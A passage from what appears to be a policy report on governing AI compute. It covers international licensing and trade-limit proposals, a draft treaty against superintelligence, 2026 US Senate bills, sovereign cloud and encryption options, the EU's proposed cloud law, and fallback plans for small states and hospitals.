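1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards. Countries might have to license the development of models that take more than 10^24 calculations to train, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips.
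2. Auditors check whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They may also refuse to export chips and models to such a country.
4. A country that does not adopt these trade limits can lose its own certificate.

The licensing rules would also cover rented compute, because a licensed data centre could not serve an unlicensed AI company. A developer in an uncertified country would therefore have to find both its chips and its cloud provider outside the system.

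The fourth step is optional in the proposal but has the largest effect on enforcement. States usually leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishing it reduces their own trade. If every member's law already contains the trade limits, a member that wants to avoid them has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues point out that this could also make the agreement collapse faster. If one of a few key markets left, the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it, and they might prefer to drop the requirement or the whole agreement.

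The proposed agreements are modeled on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of this improvement. In finance, 76% of countries complied with the main international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is better evidence of influence over outsiders, since most of those countries are not members of the Financial Action Task Force, the group that writes the recommendations. But the compliance rates measure the laws that countries had passed more than the laundering they prevented.

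Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review which found that international treaties were most likely to work when they had enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance. The review found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, so it supports trade limits more than it supports treaties.

Joining could be cheap for a small country. The organisation would inspect companies for any government that asked, so a country with few AI experts would not need its own inspectors. Governments with leading developers would do the inspections themselves, to keep outsiders away from their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, where they expect slower progress.

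The import ban would be the weakest part in practice because it depends on tracing AI through a supply chain. The Montreal members gave up trying to do that for circuit boards. Certified countries could more easily ban an uncertified developer's own model or app than every product made with it.

The ban would also work badly against a country that makes the members' chips. If Taiwan were uncertified and its factories used local AI systems to find faults in their chips, the ban could cover those chips. Members would almost certainly exempt them, so Taiwan would have less reason to seek a certificate than countries whose exports matter less. Export limits would put more pressure on Taiwan, because the companies that make chipmaking machines are in countries that might join.

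Trager and colleagues also discuss a smaller club of aligned countries. It could start sooner and share secrets more freely, but states outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. They suggest that a club with stricter standards could exist alongside a worldwide system. They also recommend the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, under which a buyer that one member has refused cannot simply go to another. China's reactors in Pakistan suggest that such a policy depends on members being willing to give up sales.

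### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is much stricter because it aims to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for any above 10^22. They would have to put every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility. With 16 of these chips, a training run of 10^22 calculations takes about a week, while reaching the banned level takes two years.

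Under the draft's chip rules, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale until it is installed at a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The default would be to approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-parties. The rules for selling chipmaking machines are stricter, even between members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Members would need permission to sell a non-party even ordinary advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre process and so includes many chips unrelated to AI.

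Non-parties could still rent AI chips inside member states, where inspectors would check that they weren't used for banned training. Scher and colleagues say members could later end these rentals and even stop non-parties from using hosted models. Under the draft, monitoring starts at 16 chips for any customer, far below the limit of about 758 H100s in the American remote access rule.

A third case involves both chips and people. A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft makes each member responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. If the engineer's country is not a member, the draft doesn't require it to stop the engineer, so enforcement depends on the other two countries.

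The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its executive council, which others could join later. Both would at first rely on factories elsewhere, above all in Taiwan, but the draft does not assume that Taiwan would sign. Taiwan is outside the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

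This solution is plausible as far as American officials are concerned, since TSMC already follows their export rules. China's role is more difficult because the council would appoint the head of the inspectorate, and either member could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Beijing would gain a say over how inspectors supervised Taiwan's most important industry, and Taiwan would have no vote. Taiwan's government might well refuse, and the draft's main threat, to stop supplying equipment, would also cut off the members' own chip supply.

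Leaving would be as hard as staying out, because a member would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. The draft permits cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone, member or not, who appears to be building superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but non-members would have made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack that "occurs". Many governments deny that this right permits a strike on a danger that is still some way off.

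Scher and colleagues do not expect the treaty soon. They wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it, and they propose starting with confidence-building measures such as sharing information. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 9,000 chips now would need about 1,000 in two years and 111 in four, so a non-party would have fewer and fewer chips to hide. For this reason the draft also bans some AI research. Members could respond to such research in a non-party with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or force, but a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find than a data centre.

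### American bills of 2026

A country can also act first and use its exports to get other countries to follow. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on subjects including federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the gains from AI with workers, and union jobs at new data centres.

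The U.S. Senate bill also contains an export ban. As soon as the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to ones that Congress had yet to pass. Hardly any country would meet this test, and the United States would not meet it either. The ban covers all kinds of chips, computers and networking equipment, including re-exports from one foreign country to another. Read literally, it could stop an American factory from sending unfinished AI chips to Taiwan for packaging.

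The ban is a serious attempt to prevent leakage, since a developer that could not build in Virginia would otherwise build in Canada. But the bill does not limit imports of computing services or AI models, so an American company could still train in a foreign data centre that already had its chips, or use a model hosted in China. Existing American data centres could also carry on as before. Nor does the bill address the possibility that countries losing American chips might withhold the parts and machines that American companies need.

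In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is much less specific about other countries. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, it would commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls". The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* does not mention foreign suppliers of chips, models or services.

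Neither bill is law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the second as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the bill a "profound mistake" that would give up medical advances and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Those losses would be real even if every country joined. If others stayed out, Americans would suffer the losses while foreign developers made the products, which is why several executives have made their support conditional. The March bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if other countries did too.

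### Hold-outs and home-made chips

A state that stays out of an agreement can gain from the members' restraint. If the members stop training larger models, a state outside that continues may soon have the best one, and customers in member states will want it. A chipmaker outside the agreement becomes more valuable each time a rival joins and accepts limits on its output. In Emerson's terms, the outsider gains power over the members because they have fewer alternatives. It can then demand concessions for joining, as China and India did over CFCs.

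Paying hold-outs to join may be worthwhile. The Montreal fund cost a few billion dollars over several decades, and it brought in the two largest countries that might have replaced the members' production. A hold-out's leverage also depends on what it lacks. Taiwan could profit from staying out only as long as foreign companies serviced its machines. A country with cheap electricity but no chips would have little to sell if the members refused to supply it. The members' position is weakest against a state that can build the whole supply chain at home, and China comes closest to that.

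The other objection is that trade bans push non-parties to become self-sufficient. India learned to build its own reactors after Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant after the United States restricted fuel for its research reactors. American chip controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. A ban that lowers leakage this year can therefore raise it in ten years, when non-parties have their own factories and members have lost sales and influence.

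China wanted its own chips long before the controls, however. A 2015 government plan aimed to make most of its core components at home by 2025, and officials reportedly told Chinese companies in 2025 to avoid some Nvidia chips that they were allowed to buy. The speed of imitation also depends on what the members withhold. A country that cannot buy chips may learn to make them with imported machines, but copying the machines takes far longer. This supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's choice to control machines more tightly than chips. It also means that non-parties could easily get around an agreement that left out the Netherlands and Japan.

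Supervised access further reduces a non-party's incentive to spend many billions on factories, whether it rents monitored chips or buys them after showing that it follows the limits. Its government will still ask how long the access will last. The American order that closed two Anthropic models to foreigners for weeks in June 2026 came without notice or appeal, and a non-party that remembers it may build its own chips anyway. The Montreal exemption was more reassuring because the members decided on it together, under published conditions that a state could meet by its own conduct.

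## What buyers of foreign computing power can do

Few of the governments that lost access to American models in June 2026 could build replacements. Most will go on renting foreign compute and using foreign models, but they can choose whom to buy from, on what terms, and what to keep at home. Many safeguards that stop a foreign government from reading a buyer's data don't help if that government orders the service to stop, so buyers have to consider the two risks separately.

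### Sovereign clouds from American companies

A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud service arranged to limit foreign control through rules on location, staff, ownership or encryption keys. The large American companies all sell one, and Chavez describes how they differ. EU residents run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has its own management and will eventually employ only EU citizens. Microsoft has promised European oversight, encryption keys held by customers, and a legal challenge to any order to suspend its European operations. Google's options range from software controls on its ordinary cloud to a local partner's data centre with no connection to outside networks.

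None of these arrangements can stop a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Chavez thinks they can slow one down, make it harder to hide and give a local partner grounds to challenge it. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply in June. If a ministry's local operator could keep the machines running for six weeks, the ministry would have that long to move its work elsewhere.

Moving data and staff to Europe does less to protect buyers from a foreign government's power to demand data. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, an opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for Germany's interior ministry found that the US CLOUD Act covers data that American companies hold in EU data centres. A parent company that can give its European subsidiary instructions will find it hard to argue that it has no control over the subsidiary's data.

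### When encrypted data is still readable

Encryption works better against disclosure if the customer keeps the keys. A hospital that sends a chest scan to a hosted model under this arrangement would go through these steps:

1. The hospital's computer encrypts the scan with a new key. It then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the hospital's own equipment.
2. The operator stores the encrypted scan and the encrypted key. If a court orders the operator to hand them over now, it gets only scrambled data.
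3. A doctor asks the model to read the scan. The server sends the encrypted key to the hospital, which unlocks it and sends it back over a secure connection.
4. The server decrypts the scan in its memory and the model reads it. For those few seconds, anyone who controls the server can copy the scan.
5. The model writes its report, which is also readable until the server encrypts it and deletes the key.

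If only the hospital holds the key to its encrypted scans, an order to the operator for five years of stored scans would fail, but an order to copy each new scan as the model processes it could succeed. The operator can also see which hospital sent scans, when and how many. Some services advertise customer-managed keys but keep the master key on the operator's equipment, so the customer has to trust the operator not to use it.

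*Confidential computing* protects the scan during step 4. The processor encrypts part of its memory with a key made inside the chip and lets only one program use that part. The chip sends the hospital a signed statement identifying the program. The hospital releases the scan's key only if the signature is valid and the program is the one it approved. The approved program can then read the scan, while the operator's staff see only encrypted memory.

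The hospital now has to trust the companies that design the chips, mainly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American, and whoever has physical access to the server. In 2025 researchers extracted the secret keys behind such signatures from Intel and AMD chips by placing a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. An operator could do the same in its own building. Chavez considers this way of protecting data close to ready for running models but not for training large ones. It can also conflict with safety measures such as Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable 5 data, because a developer has to read the data to investigate misuse.

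Neither technique limits cutoff power. A hospital whose only archive is in a foreign cloud would lose the archive if the provider closed its account, even if it still had every key.

### The EU's proposed cloud law

The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order to Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share held by EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The law would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) lists the conditions for each level, which add to those of the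 level below.

| Level | Main conditions | Who checks | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | The provider itself | 70% |
| 2 | Support staff work in the EU, and safeguards stop a foreign owner or government from reading data, disrupting the service or imposing its sanctions | Independent auditor | 20% |
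| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country; staff are EU citizens | Independent auditor | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control over how the software develops, and the highest cybersecurity certificate | Independent auditor | About 1% |

The shares are the Commission's expectations. Digital Magazin reports them for the first three levels, and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports the share for the fourth.

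Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to identify the public activities that matter to public order and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. Other public bodies would use level 1. A body that had to change providers would have at most 12 months to do so. It could ignore the levels if no suitable service existed, a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or the cost was disproportionate.

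Level 1 would leave most government data about as exposed to American orders as it is now, because an American company can meet its conditions by setting up a European subsidiary. Level 1 is stricter about China. A provider under foreign control must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and Chinese law requires such reporting.

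Level 2 is harder to interpret. It would require an American-owned provider to have safeguards that prevent its parent from making it carry out American sanctions, but no safeguard releases the parent from American law. A strict auditor would therefore fail every such provider, while a lenient one might accept European staff and a promise to go to court. The authority in the country where a provider has its head office or registered office would decide whether it qualifies, although other countries could object and the Commission would settle disputes. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing" for this reason.

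Neither the Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, has settled its position, and both must agree on a text. The Parliament's two negotiators published a draft report on 11 November. It would put critical healthcare information at level 3, cut the time for changing providers to six months and extend the levels to critical activities in private companies, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The Council's draft leaves out defence and national security. On 1 December telecoms ministers only took note of a progress report, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*, though Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) quotes Virkkunen welcoming constructive progress.

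The cost is also in dispute. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports a study by the think tank ECIPE that put it at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of that would arise only if the rules spread to private companies. The remaining €35 billion or so is still roughly twice the Commission's figure. Most of the expense would come from rewriting software that companies built around one provider's tools, a real cost that the Commission may have underestimated.

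Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on foreign clouds. The expected shares support this view, because if only a tenth of government data needs a provider free of foreign control, European companies gain a small protected market and American companies keep most of their existing business.

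### Ownership rules and American promises

Chavez thinks ownership rules address the wrong problem, because the power to order a cutoff or demand data belongs to the US government. No provider can sign that power away, and only Washington can limit it. He proposes that the United States make binding commitments to allies and trusted partners. It could cut them off only for specified reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights, and would normally give notice and time to fix the problem. Services such as health care would keep running even during a full cutoff. Requests for a foreign public body's data would normally go to that body, not its cloud provider. Washington could first put these terms into deals under its AI export programme, and Congress could later make them law.

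The United Arab Emirates (UAE) already has a promise of continued access to American chips. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 agreed on rules to protect American technology, and the American and Emirati governments later set up a partnership with security standards, audits and joint oversight. The Trump administration promised access as long as the UAE keeps to the security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad". The UAE also had to accept limits on cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

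The promise is not a law, and it covers the supply of chips but not hosted models, so the June order barred users in Abu Dhabi along with everyone else abroad. Under the November chip rule, the US government also decides which companies may bring chips into the UAE without a licence. The UAE had reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and a country that spends a thousandth of that can't expect the same attention.

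Satellite navigation is the best precedent for both sides. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it promised to build future satellites without the ability to do so. Chavez cites this as evidence that Washington can restrain itself. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway, because the United States could still deny the service in a crisis. The 2007 promise was unusually strong because it meant removing a capability from the hardware. The government's ability to send Anthropic a letter can't be removed that way, so a promise about AI models would depend on law and habit.

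The European reply to Chavez is that the EU can decide who may own its providers without anyone else's permission. He accepts that few other tools have this advantage, but argues that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models. The Commission's annex excludes hardware at every level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

That omission is less serious than it looks, because the levels focus on the operator and its software, where a cutoff would take effect fastest. A European-owned provider that also operates in the United States may fall under American disclosure law. From level 2, the annex requires such a provider to separate itself from its American subsidiaries.

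Chavez also suggests that binding American assurances would give the Commission grounds to approve American providers for level 3. The proposed text makes this difficult because an approved country must have no measures to compel a provider to disrupt a service or enforce sanctions, unless European law also considers them legitimate. An assurance under an export programme would leave the American sanctions laws in place. For approval, either Congress would have to change those laws or the Commission would have to interpret its condition leniently.

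### Models and machines under the buyer's control

A government can limit both powers at once by running a model with published weights on its own machines, because there is then no foreign operator to receive an order. The European Parliament briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that small language models can run on ordinary computers while large ones need powerful servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

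Woodward and Rogoyski report tests by the British and American governments of how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. In a simulated 32-step break-in, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished in six or seven. A defender who relies on Kimi K3 would have a useful tool, but some attackers would have stronger ones. The gap may be smaller in work such as sorting scans.

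Published weights carry political risks too. Reports in July suggested that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with enough chips to run them. A government that only uses an open model through somebody else's cloud can lose access to it as easily as to a closed one.

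Countries can share data centres. The EU plans *gigafactories*, data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. The formal call for proposals opened on 30 July 2026 and aims to mobilise €20 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). In November Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of seven sites costing about €30 billion in total. If countries split the cost and the chips by population, a member state of five million people, about 1.1% of the EU, would pay about €330 million and get the use of about 7,800 chips. The chips would still be imported, and a small member might have to wait behind larger ones in an emergency.

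The proposed law would also create a voluntary EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could rent spare computing capacity to one another at cost. The lender would have to own the hardware, directly or through a body it controls, so there would be no operator for either foreign power to act on.

A state that wants copies of its records abroad, for example in case of invasion, can set up a *data embassy*. Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in 2017 under which Estonia keeps essential government databases, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission and its courts may not seize the data. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments host data there under their own law.

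Data embassies limit the powers of the host country, but not those of the country where the operator has its headquarters. If Estonia had rented its space in Luxembourg from an American cloud company, Luxembourg's promise would not release that company from an American warrant. The arrangement works because Estonia controls its own servers there.

### Leaving in time

Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use to maintain the software for a while if an order forced the company to stop its service. A partner would also need data centres, staff who understand the code and somebody to fix new security flaws, so the copy is useful only to a partner that has practised using it.

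Russia's experience shows the risk of depending on foreign computing power without an exit plan. Duffy, in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, describes how American cloud companies stopped accepting new Russian customers in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2024 the US Treasury made them drop their existing ones. Russian companies had two years' warning but no large enough domestic replacement. Russia needed 30,000 new data centre racks a year but expected to add only 4,600 in 2025. Companies patched together local software that lacked regular updates, and in July 2025 hackers exploited such weaknesses at the airline Aeroflot, which cancelled dozens of flights. Russia was at war and under many other sanctions, so a US ally would probably suffer less from losing the same services, but the ally would face the same shortage of alternatives.

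Customers can prepare to switch providers by keeping their data in formats that others can read, and EU law already gives them rights to switch. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, keeping an open-weight model at home, and regularly testing the changeover. Amazon and Microsoft would count as one supplier for this purpose because both are subject to the US government. The other producer country is China, and an American ally that bought hosted models there would be exposed to the Chinese government's powers instead. Running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines would avoid most of that problem.

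### What a small state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on course to train frontier models independently. They propose cheaper measures: negotiated guarantees of access, domestic capacity to run models, stored copies of open-weight models, shared regional machines, trained people and ordinary cybersecurity. The table compares these measures and includes Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates where they provide them.

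| Safeguard | Effect on cutoff power | Effect on disclosure power | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sovereign cloud | Delays a cutoff | Small without customer-held keys | Often higher prices and fewer features | The parent company must obey its government |
| Customer-held keys | None | Protects stored data | Key equipment and staff | Data while a model reads it |
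| Confidential computing | None | Protects most data in use | Suitable chips and software checks | Chip makers' keys; physical attacks by the operator |
| European-owned cloud | Removes orders to the operator | Removes most orders to the operator | Rewriting software to move | Imported chips and foreign software |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Strong | Strong | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips and newer models |
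| Shared regional capacity | Strong if the operator is local | Strong if the operator is local | Hundreds of millions for a small EU state | Partners' priorities and imported chips |
| Data embassy | Binds only the host country | Binds only the host country | A treaty and duplicate servers | The operator's home government |
| American assurance | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Concessions, such as limits on ties with China | A change of policy in Washington |

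Suppose a country of five million people spends $120 million on machines that last four years, or $30 million a year. It also spends $20 million a year on people to test and run models, and $5 million a year to adapt one open model to its language and hospitals. The total is $55 million a year, or $11 a person, before electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, $120 million buys 2,400 to 4,000 chips, enough to run 37 to 62 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

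That would keep essential services going, though it would not give every company a replacement for its American model. A poorer state may do better to begin with passwords, software updates and backups, because most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on these almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training models. They also think a country cannot buy access to the best American models alone and should negotiate for it together with others. Allies began asking for this after the June order.

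### Three safeguards for the hospitals

The hospitals that use a foreign model to flag urgent chest scans could start by moving to a sovereign cloud that an American company runs in their own country, and holding their own encryption keys. A foreign court could then no longer get their archive in readable form. It could still order the operator to copy new scans while the model reads them, and an order to cut off the service would still work. The safeguard costs little and protects the largest store of records, so it is worth having despite these gaps.

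The hospitals could also move to a European-owned cloud at level 3, which the European Parliament's draft would require for critical health information. This would put the cloud operator, but not the developer, outside the reach of the developer's government. If the developer offers its model only on its own servers, the hospitals' archive would be safer, but they would be as exposed as before whenever they used the model. If the developer licenses the weights to the European operator, its government could order it to withdraw the licence. The operator's copy would still run, but using it might breach the contract.

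The last possibility is to run a smaller open-weight model on the hospitals' own machines. Suppose 10 urgent scans arrive each day, and the foreign model flags 95% of them while the local one flags 90%. Over an 18-day cutoff, the foreign model would have flagged 171 of the 180 urgent scans and the local one would flag 162, so nine more patients would wait in the ordinary queue. Without a fallback, all 180 would wait, unless the hospitals had enough radiologists to read every scan as it arrived.

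The local model must pass the country's own tests before the cutoff, because the strict AI law applies to it too and testing on local patients takes longer than 18 days. The hospitals should also use it regularly, perhaps one day a month, so that staff learn what mistakes it makes. Once the local model is approved and working, the regulator can ban the foreign model without leaving scans unsorted, so the developer must take the threat seriously.
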